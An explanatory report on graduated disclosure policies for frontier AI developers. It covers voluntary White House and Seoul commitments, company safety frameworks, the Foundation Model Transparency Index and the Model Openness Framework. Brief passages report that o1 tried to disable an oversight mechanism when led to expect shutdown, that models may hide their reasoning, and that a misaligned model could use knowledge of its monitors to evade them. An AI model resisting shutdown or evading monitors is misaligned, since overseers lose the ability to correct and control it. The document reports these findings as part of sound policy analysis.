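# Graduated disclosure policies for AI developers

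## What a graduated disclosure policy is

A graduated disclosure policy is a set of rules for what an AI developer reveals about how it trains its models, what the models can do and how it keeps them safe. The rules divide this information into levels and specify who receives each level and under what conditions. A simple policy might have two levels. Anyone could read a summary of a new model's safety tests on the developer's website, and a government agency would get the full results a month before release.

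The two simple alternatives to a graduated policy are to publish everything and to publish nothing, and the large developers do neither. Full publication has no natural stopping point. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that even the most open laboratories could go further, for instance by putting always-on webcams and microphones in their meeting rooms. Publishing everything would also give every reader the weak points of safeguards and the working notes of dangerous experiments. Publishing nothing protects this information, but customers, researchers and governments then know only what they can find out by using the product. A graduated policy is an attempt to get most of the benefit of publication without most of the harm, but somebody has to decide which information belongs on which level.

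Such policies mostly concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Because "most capable" is imprecise, laws usually identify these companies by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). California's SB 53, whose text AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, sets the threshold for a frontier developer at 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A company that uses only 10^24 operations is not a frontier developer under that law, whatever its model can do. Companies above the threshold with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have further duties.

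### The five choices

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, identifies what information to disclose and to whom as the two core questions for any disclosure rule. A working policy also has to specify how much detail each reader gets, when they get it, and who checks that the information is true.

A developer can disclose information about training data and methods, compute, capabilities, safeguards, governance (who in the company decides, and by what rules) and incidents. Developers publish much of this in two kinds of document. A safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is a developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card, also called a model card or transparency report, describes one model and its tests. The card for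 OpenAI's o1, which Bommasani and colleagues quote, reports that the model tried to disable an oversight mechanism in 5% of runs of a test that led it to expect a shutdown.

Developers also make alignment commitments, which are public promises about how they will make or keep their models' behaviour in line with stated aims. A hypothetical example is "we will never train a model on whether its chain of thought looks acceptable". The chain of thought is the text a model writes as it reasons before it answers. Developers read it for signs of trouble, and Bommasani and colleagues cite OpenAI research in which models under that kind of training pressure could learn to hide their intentions. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that some advanced internal models show signs of concealing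 their reasoning. Only someone with access to the training records could tell whether a developer had kept the promise in the example, so the credibility of such commitments depends heavily on disclosure.

The possible readers are the public, business customers, vetted experts, third-party assessors and governments. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) point out in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that these readers need different information because they make different decisions. A third-party assessor is an outside body that examines a developer's models or practices using non-public information. OpenAI made agreements with four such assessors in late 2026: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may see model checkpoints (saved states of a model in training), source code and training data, depending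 on what each evaluation needs. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, describes a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation under which firms would tell the US government how they use AI to build new models. Bommasani and colleagues would often put the public first, since citizens, journalists and academics tend to notice technological harms before anyone else.

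A disclosure can range from a verdict alone ("low risk") to a summary to the full record. Developers can adjust the level of detail by redacting a report, or removing passages before it reaches a wider readership. For example, a developer might black out the names of the viruses in a biology test. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but requires them to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. Too little detail can make a disclosure useless. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* cites an independent analyst who read OpenAI's published biological-risk results for its o1-preview model and still could not tell whether the model met OpenAI's definition of high risk.

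Timing matters as much as content. A developer can report before training, during it, when its own staff start to use the model, at release, or after an incident. Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it, often begins well before release, and some models used this way are never released. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's researchers, who used the coding system Codex to monitor and debug the training of later Codex versions. A policy that begins at release does not cover this internal use. Even then, the report can come late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information on the model's safety tests, according to Transformer. Reports also don't have to reach every reader at the same time, and *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI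 Development* (2024) leaves open whether governments should get them on a different schedule from other developers and outside experts.

Then somebody has to check. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* found in late 2026 that much of the testing still happens inside the companies that build the models. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that the companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". The alternatives are contractors paid by the developer, independent assessors with real access, and regulators.

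### Reasons to disclose

The first benefit is accountability. A published claim about a safeguard lets outsiders hold the developer to it later, and Charnock and colleagues count this record among the main sources of trust in a company's internal practices. Disclosure alone does not correct any harm, though. Bommasani and colleagues discuss the complaint of "transparency washing", in which developers keep publishing reports but change nothing else. They propose public reporting against clear standards, with a plan for how people will use the reports.

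Outsiders also find errors. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. According to Bostrom, developers get plenty of objective feedback on what a system can do but much less on whether it is safe. This leaves more room for wishful thinking about safety, so an outside view should correct more there. Rein had private access, however, so his case supports letting experts in but is little evidence about publishing to everyone.

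Finally, governments need time to prepare. If a developer learns that its model can explain new routes to a biological weapon, biosecurity officials can't start work on defences until they know about it. Bommasani and colleagues add that, more routinely, disclosure helps agencies vet the AI services they buy, shows legislatures what developers already do so they can write better rules, and lets enforcement offices with few staff focus on the worst conduct.

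### Reasons to hold back

Developers tend to object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), which scored 14 developers on public transparency, reports that some cited trade secrets as a reason to withhold details of their models, and legal exposure as a reason to withhold details of their data. The concern about trade secrets is real but easy to exaggerate. Bommasani and colleagues reply that a developer loses little by publishing what its competitors already know, and that more sensitive material can go to a government that can keep it secure.

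*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when the spread of true information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a clear example. A general idea can also be hazardous, because merely showing that something is possible, as the first nuclear bomb did, encourages others to try. Secrecy can be hazardous too, since an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable.

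A description of a safeguard can also help people get around it. Charnock and colleagues extend this worry to the models themselves, because a misaligned model could use information about its monitors to evade them. These concerns apply much more to specific details than to general information, so developers can describe broad risks publicly and report a particular vulnerability first to those who can fix it.

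The last worry is that disclosure speeds up rivals, who can copy a method or react to news. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a developer revealed it had moved a large share of its computing power to internal research, competitors might feel compelled to accelerate their own. They propose publishing a coarse summary and giving the figures to regulators, or to third parties under a confidentiality agreement.

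### Openness in separate parts

These reasons apply more strongly to some kinds of information than to others, so whether openness is good has to be judged separately for each kind. Bostrom made an early statement of this view in his paper, which first appeared as a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (Bostrom, 2016) and was published in a journal under the same title the next year. He described openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions that each admits of degrees". For example, a laboratory can be very open about its safety techniques and quite closed about its code. Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) took the same view in *Clopen AI*, a commentary on the debate.

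Bostrom's concern is that sharing science and source code would tighten the race between AI developers. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data still separate them, and the leader's margin shrinks. Suppose that a finished system needs six more months of work before its makers can control it. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would have to give up first place, and among many close competitors at least one will probably skip the work. This danger arises in the last stage of development, since most of what a laboratory publishes many years earlier would have spread anyway. A developer might therefore start open and close later, but Bostrom noted that openness a developer can reverse is not a credible promise to share the eventual benefits.

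He judged the other parts differently. He considered openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it did not lead to too much openness in other areas. He generally welcomed openness about values, goals and governance, because rivals who expect to gain from each other's success have less reason to cut corners. He had mixed views on openness about capabilities, because it could help governments and the public see what was coming and plan for it, but competitors could see it too.

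Bostrom offered no data for these arguments and called them tentative. He said his separate verdicts apply only if a developer can reveal one thing without revealing much about another, but a detailed account of a safety technique may well also describe the model it protects. He mentioned in passing that some developers might aim disclosures at chosen audiences, but he did not set out the levels, readers or timetable that a graduated policy needs.

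### One test score under five policies

In a hypothetical case, a developer gives its new model 100 questions before release on how to fix failed laboratory experiments with dangerous viruses. The model answers 71 correctly, compared with an average of 40 for expert virologists. The developer's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards whenever a model outscores the experts.

1. Under a policy of silence the score stays inside the company. The developer may have added the safeguards or may not have, and a health agency has no reason to prepare.

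2. The developer publishes a verdict: its system card puts the model in the "high" risk class and gives no score. Microsoft's framework promises to share a model's risk classification, together with information on its evaluations, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). With the classification alone, readers learn what the developer concluded and cannot judge whether the test supports it.

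3. The system card gives both scores and a page on method, including how many attempts the model had at each question. This is closer to what OpenAI has promised, which includes the scope of testing and the capability evaluations for each risk category that it tracks. Outsiders can now compare the model with its successor and argue about the threshold. They still cannot see whether the questions were any good, and anyone looking for help with viruses has learned that this model is worth a try.

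4. The public gets the same page, and a government agency and a third-party assessor get the questions, the answers and the full transcripts. This is graduated disclosure in the full sense. The assessor might discover that 25 of the questions had appeared in the training data, so that 71 overstates the model's skill, or that the testers gave it one attempt where a patient user would make ten, so that 71 understates it. The public reads the assessor's conclusion and has to decide how far to trust it.

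5. The developer publishes everything, raw data included. Any laboratory can rerun the test, and mistakes in it should come to light quickly. The answer key, however, is a troubleshooting manual for work with dangerous viruses. The test itself also wears out, because once the questions are on the internet they can end up in the training data of later models, and a high score then no longer distinguishes skill from memory.

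## What voluntary commitments promised and what outsiders could check

The first broad promises of disclosure from AI developers came in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* contains one firm promise to publish. The companies agreed to write public reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". These reports should cover safety evaluations, the model's main limitations, its effects on society, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Results on dangerous capabilities belong in the report only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". Signatories would also join a forum that "can facilitate"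 sharing information on new capabilities and threats with governments and other companies. Together, the reports and the forum resemble a graduated policy with two levels, but the private level has no required content, neither level has a deadline or a minimum amount of detail, and nobody had the job of checking.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which they had agreed with the British and South Korean governments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. They also promised "public transparency" about how they carried out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They were still to share more detailed information that they could not publish with "trusted actors", including their home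 governments, "as appropriate".

The Seoul text is closer to graduated disclosure, because it has a rule for deciding which information goes to the public and which goes only to a smaller group. However, each company applies the rule to itself, and the public can't see what the company held back.

### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, examines whether the 16 signatories kept their word. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. Three of them, for example, cover the commitment on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The three indicators are whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, has a programme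 to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it.

For each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, the researchers collected documents that the company had released by the end of 2024, such as blog posts, model cards and policies. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company got a 1 if its public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and a 0 otherwise. Two of the researchers scored every pair independently, with a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 76% of the pairs, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

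The average score was about 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places.

The companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored 0%. (The paper also gives 22.9% in one place, but its scores for individual companies are consistent with the lower figure.) OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators. Only Anthropic had published evidence of a programme against insider threats.

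The 11 companies that scored 0% may still have protected their weights, because the study could assess only what they published. A company that kept its weights on isolated machines behind three locked doors and one that kept them on an ordinary shared server would both score 0% if neither published anything about it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point out that the signatories had mostly promised to do things, without promising to publish proof. A company may also have a good security reason for silence. But at least one company had published enough to satisfy each of the three indicators, so the others could probably have said more without much risk.

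The commitment on public reporting is different because the company promised the document itself. A missing document is therefore a broken promise, unless the researchers overlooked it. They could have, because companies sometimes remove old pages or make them hard to find. All 16 companies had reported their models' capabilities, which also helps market the models. OpenAI ranked first overall but missed the indicators for reporting limitations and domains of appropriate use.

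High scores also need careful interpretation. Companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for watermarking because they had nothing to watermark. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against that goal, because the commitment says only that companies will work on "protecting children".

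The proposed remedy is for each company to publish a report six months after it signs, listing what it did for each commitment. These reports would clarify many of the ambiguous zeros, although someone would still have to verify what the companies reported.

### Scoring the companies' own frameworks

The Seoul commitments led companies to publish safety frameworks, a second kind of document that outsiders could score. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the research organisation SaferAI assessed the twelve companies that had published one. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

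These scores measure something different from those of Wang and colleagues. SaferAI graded the companies' written promises and did not test whether the companies had kept them. A company with careful habits but a vague framework would therefore score lower than one with an excellent framework that nobody follows.

Several criteria concern disclosure, and the results depend heavily on the intended reader:

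| What the framework promises to disclose | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of model evaluations, to any reader | 77% | 64% | 43% |
| Risk assessments, to the public | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| How the company governs risk, to the public | 50% | 75% | 10% |
| Risk information, to governments and peers | 90% | 10% | 50% |

In its framework, OpenAI promises a good deal to the public but almost nothing specific to governments. Google DeepMind aims to tell "appropriate government authorities" about certain dangerous models but makes no commitment to publish evaluation results. A single transparency score would hide this difference. Anthropic's scores are based on the policy it replaced in February 2026.

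All 12 companies scored 0% on one criterion, a promise to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. This matters for any policy in which the public relies on an assessor's conclusions, because if a developer can edit or block the report, readers can't tell whether a favorable result reflects what the assessor found.

SaferAI also found that some promises had become weaker. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places. For example, a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases became "we may notify". Google DeepMind's framework had named three internal councils with a role in safety decisions, but a later version refers to an "appropriate governance function". Neither company gave a clear justification for these changes. Each may have had sound reasons, or may have changed the document without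 changing its practice, but readers cannot tell by comparing the versions.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also sought unpublished information by surveying companies. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, sent nine companies 35 questions on matters such as whistleblower policies and internal deployment, and five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on the survey responses and on public evidence up to June 2026. For information sharing, Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a B-, and the other six got a D+ or lower.

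These grades are a rough guide to disclosure. The information-sharing category includes whether a company publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model), how it lobbies on AI laws, and whether it endorsed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. A company could therefore publish every test result and still lose marks for its lobbying or political positions. The reviewers also chose their own weights for the indicators.

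The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it had to assume official company reports were truthful, and that it had difficulty distinguishing poor transparency from poor safety practice. It did not try to grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. Protecting weights was one of the eight White House commitments, and three years later outsiders still could not assess it.

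### When is a model released, and when is it frontier?

Even a promise to publish can be hard to check if its terms are vague. Two disputes in spring 2025 depended on what "release" and "frontier" meant.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in late March and promoted it as its most intelligent model, but published no model card for about three weeks. Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that the company considered this an "experimental" release to gather feedback before the full launch. She said Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter that accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments and asked it to count a model as deployed once the public can use it. Google said it was honouring the commitments.

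OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers in April without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get one because it was "not a frontier model". When GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT in May, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, added that it introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was not more intelligent than the company's o3. OpenAI did publish some of its safety scores on a new web page.

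OpenAI had the better case under the White House text. The version it signed in July 2023 covered models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", as Wang and colleagues report. The September version changed the comparison to the signatory's own most advanced model. GPT-4.1 was cheaper and more practical than OpenAI's best model and plausibly fell outside both versions. The missing card still did some harm, because many businesses build products on models below the frontier and would have liked to know how GPT-4.1 behaved in safety tests.

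Google's explanation is harder to accept. Gemini 2.5 Pro was at the frontier by Google's own account, and people outside the company were using it. Neither set of commitments makes an exception for experimental models. But neither sets a publication date, and there is no agreed definition of "too late", so it is difficult to show that a report three weeks late broke the letter of the promise. Outsiders can still fairly complain that Google published too late to inform the first users.

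Each company judged itself by its own definitions. A training compute threshold would leave developers less discretion, since a model either exceeds the number or does not, but outsiders would need to know how much compute the developer had used, which developers often keep private. A date is easier to check. If the promise had been to publish on the first day that anyone outside the company could use the model, the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro would have ended quickly.

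### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Some commitments concern what a company will do if it finds a danger. The best-known example was in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework that ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. The original policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 removed the commitment in February 2026.

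Anthropic's main reason for dropping its core safety pledge was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government* reports a further reason, that no company can contain the higher levels of risk alone.

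The old pledge was already less firm than it sounded. SaferAI quotes a clause that allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. Still, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises others relied on and made it harder for companies and governments to trust each other in future. He gave the company credit for announcing the change in advance but thought its reputation should still suffer. Mowshowitz reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the new policy, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake from the start and prefers aspirational goals.

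These positions are more compatible than they look. Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would have achieved little. But if that justified dropping the pledge in 2026, the company could have foreseen it when it made the pledge, and people who trusted that pledge have reason to trust its next one less. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally.

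Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to publish more. It now issues Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out safety goals with target dates, and regular Risk Reports on what its models can do and what threats they pose. Anyone can check whether a report has appeared, but outsiders can test a promise to pause under certain conditions only if those conditions arise and they learn of it. SaferAI also noted that Anthropic explained this revision at length, whereas xAI and Google DeepMind did not do so for theirs.

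In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards, by 1 January 2027. The method had to match or beat everything found by participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it ran between April and September. The archive preserves the original wording and dates, so readers can see that Anthropic did not weaken the goal without saying so, but Anthropic made the comparison itself.

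Then, on 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that safety and security measures had to keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company was facing growing criticism from people concerned with AI safety, and its shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. This is some evidence that a company can hold back without a standing pledge. It is weaker evidence about the old pledge, which concerned training, because a company that pauses general release can still train new models or use them internally.

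### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page, entirely voluntary agreement. According to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the president described the approach as corporate "self-policing".

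The accord asks each company for four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they do not hack into systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and fixes any problems.
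- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

The information therefore goes from the engineers to the auditor and then to the board, but none of the four layers includes a report to the public or the government. The 2023 commitments promised public reports but provided no auditor to verify them. A company that followed both the four layers and the commitments would publish its own account of its models and keep the independent auditor's account private.

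The accord also names no common auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Two auditors could therefore reach the same favourable verdict even if one spent a week reading a company's written procedures and the other spent months attacking its monitoring system. Without access to the reports, the public could not tell the two audits apart.

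The government has since added some dates. On 3 December, members of its AI task force met the signatories, with SpaceX attending in place of xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date to review compliance.

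These deadlines make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, which had none. But they mostly let outsiders check whether a company has set up its processes, and outsiders learn little about what those processes find. Some signatories have gone further on their own. OpenAI has agreements with four outside assessors, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have pledged to admit embedded evaluators. The only step the companies specifically agreed to announce under the accord is a process for putting in place controls on their models' alignment, also due by 31 December.

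## Scoring disclosure: the Foundation Model Transparency Index and the Model Openness Framework

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other American universities, measures companies against a common list of things they could tell the public. "Foundation model" is the researchers' term for a large general-purpose model that can support many different products. The index covers disclosures whether or not a company promised to make them, whereas the studies of the White House and Seoul commitments measured companies against their own promises.

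The index has had three editions, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. In October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated the third as the current edition.

### How a company earns a point

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. In the latest edition, 34 concern what goes into a model (data, computing power, money), 30 the model itself, and 36 its use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives each indicator a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and a sample answer. The researchers score each company on one flagship model, which in 2025 was o3 for OpenAI and Claude 4 for Anthropic.

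The index's method of gathering evidence has changed since 2023. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues searched for public documents themselves. In 2024 the developers wrote their own reports, which the team published. In 2025 seven companies wrote their own reports, and the team compiled reports for six others, including Anthropic and xAI, using an AI agent as an extra searcher. On average, the agent found relevant material that the human searchers had missed for 13 indicators per company, and missed material that they had found for eight. Some of the zero scores in 2023, when people searched without an agent, may therefore reflect documents they missed.

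Two members of the team then score every indicator independently. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company sees its draft scores and can contest them. That year companies corrected, clarified or added to their disclosures on about 19 indicators each, and gained almost ten points on average.

### Three averages that are hard to compare

In 2023, ten developers averaged 37 points on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, with scores ranging from 12 for Amazon to 54 for Meta. In 2024, 14 developers averaged 58. All scored above 12, and the highest score was 85. In 2025, 13 developers averaged just under 41, with scores ranging from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM.

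The average score rose 21 points between the 2023 and 2024 editions, which used the same 100 indicators. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* attributes much of this rise to the new reports, in which developers published information on an average of 16.6 indicators for the first time. The public did learn more, but developers released the new information largely because the researchers had asked for it.

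The 17-point fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because only nine indicators stayed the same. Another 55 were new, on subjects such as synthetic training data and whistleblower protection. The team made the remaining 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones.

Some of the Foundation Model Transparency Index's indicators became stricter. A developer could previously earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, such as "text generation", but now has to list the capabilities it specifically targeted in the later stages of training. Other indicators became easier. A company now has to name only its five largest sources of each kind of data. It can also earn a point for saying that it lacks a figure, such as energy use, if it names the supplier that has it.

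The set of companies also changed. The four newcomers, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, all finished in the bottom half. For the nine companies in both editions, the scores reported by Wan and colleagues average about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025. That six-point fall still reflects changes in the questions as well as in the companies' behaviour. Some companies' scores moved much more, in both directions: IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, from 56 to 72, while Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and the French developer Mistral from 55 to 18.

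Individual answers are better evidence that some companies have become more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. One that declined said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy.

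Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced these results. Its title fairly describes Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, but the 17-point fall is a poor measure of how far the industry as a whole has moved. The article does mention the change in criteria where it reports the fall.

### What companies disclose least

The 2025 averages for each subject show a clear pattern:

| Subject | Average share of indicators met |
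|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15% |
| How much and for what people use the model | 25% |
| Computing power | 26% |
| Effects on users, businesses and governments | 29% |
| How the company acquired its data | 31% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Release of the model | 69% |
| Rules on acceptable use | 69% |
| Safeguards for those who build on the model | 75% |

Eight of the 13 companies met none of the five indicators on the properties of training data, which include its size, languages and whether any outsider can examine it. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute they used for the final training run. Wan and colleagues add that the models thought to have used the most compute come from the most secretive developers. So in most cases outsiders cannot tell from public documents which models exceed SB 53's compute threshold.

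Companies also disclose more about their models' capabilities than their risks. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability evaluations, but only four published risk evaluations at release, and only three published evidence on how well their safeguards work. None disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers can't tell how much of a good score comes from memorization.

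The same gaps existed in 2023, when developers met 17% of the indicators on compute and 11% of those on the effects of their models. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that heavy investment makes compute a competitive secret. IBM still met all 34 indicators on what goes into a model, so these pressures do not fully determine what a company publishes. But IBM's Granite 3 8B is a fairly small model, which IBM says cost $10 million in total. IBM's openness about it is weak evidence that a frontier developer could publish the same details without losing anything.

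Disclosure improved on the security of model weights, the subject on which the White House signatories had done worst. Eight of the 13 companies now describe their measures against theft, some of them in response to requests made for the index. Anthropic and Google are among the eight, although both cite security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues argue that describing these measures in the detail required does little or no harm to security.

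### A sum of points and a class

*The Model Openness Framework* (2024) sorts models into three ranked classes instead of counting points. Each class has a list of what a developer must release to qualify. The framework considers both completeness (how many parts of the model and its development the developer has released) and openness (whether the licences let other people use, study, change and share those parts).

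- Class III, "Open Model", is the lowest. It requires the trained weights, the model's architecture and basic documents such as a model card and test results.
- Class II, "Open Tooling", requires all of that, plus the code for training, testing and running the model.
- Class I, "Open Science", requires everything in the other two classes, plus the training data and the code that prepared it.

A companion website, the Model Openness Tool, lets developers check a release against these lists and lets users see which parts they may reuse. The framework is voluntary. It is of little use for comparing the leading frontier developers, because most of them keep the weights of their best models private, and those models fall below Class III. Few well-known open models are likely to reach Class I. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases against a different standard,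 the Open Source Initiative's definition, and found that none included the account of training data that the definition requires.

Each item i has a value xᵢ, which is 1 if the developer has released the item and 0 if it has not. The score is the sum of all 100 values, x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀. A class with n required items depends on the product of their values, x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ, which is 1 if the developer has released all of them and 0 otherwise.

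Suppose two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, each score 40 on the index. Alder earns 32 points for describing its data, compute and training code, six for information on the model and two for information on its use. Birch earns none for what went into its model, ten for the model and 30 for its use, because it publishes its rules for users, bug bounty, record of security incidents and data deletion policy. A novelist who wants to know whether her books are in the training data could learn a lot from Alder's disclosures but nothing from Birch's. A hospital that wants to know what happens to its patients' records would learn much more from Birch's. The ranking places the two developers level, although a careful reader can find these differences in the separate results that the index also publishes.

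xAI and Midjourney both scored 14 out of 100 on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, but they earned only eight of those points on the same indicators. They matched on 88 indicators in total, including 80 on which neither company earned a point.

Assigning classes to Alder and Birch would give a different result from scoring them, though not necessarily a better one. If Alder released everything that Class I requires except the trained weights, it would get no class, just like Birch, which had released none of the required parts. Readers can therefore tell exactly what they will find if a developer qualifies for a class, but very little if it doesn't.

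The two systems also create different incentives. A points system rewards every extra document, so a developer can raise its score with easy disclosures and skip those it would rather not make. To qualify for a class, a developer must release every required item, but if it has already decided to withhold one, it has no incentive to release the others.

A class also works best when its items tend to be disclosed together. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) applied 24 requirements based on the index to what developers disclosed about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in 41 releases. Releases with open weights alone met 1 to 10 of them, averaging 5.19, while releases that were open source or reproducible met 14 to 18, averaging 16.07. The two groups did not overlap, so in this sample readers could use the labels "open weights" and "open source" to predict roughly how much training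 information a release disclosed.

### Do the points measure what matters?

EleutherAI, a research group that builds and releases open models, published a long criticism of the first edition. Its writers had a stake in the result, since each had either worked on BLOOMZ, one of the models in the index, or belonged to an institution involved in it. They argued that the index mostly measures how well a company documents a commercial product.

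The critics' best example was GPT-4, which got half the points for training methods and half for basic information, even though OpenAI's technical report openly declined to describe the model's architecture, hardware, training compute or data. By EleutherAI's count, open weights and access to the training data were worth three points out of 100. A research project could also lose points for not reporting information it had no way to collect, such as the number of people affected by a model that anyone can download and run. After correcting what they considered errors, the critics gave BLOOMZ 85%, while the highest official score for any developer was 54%.

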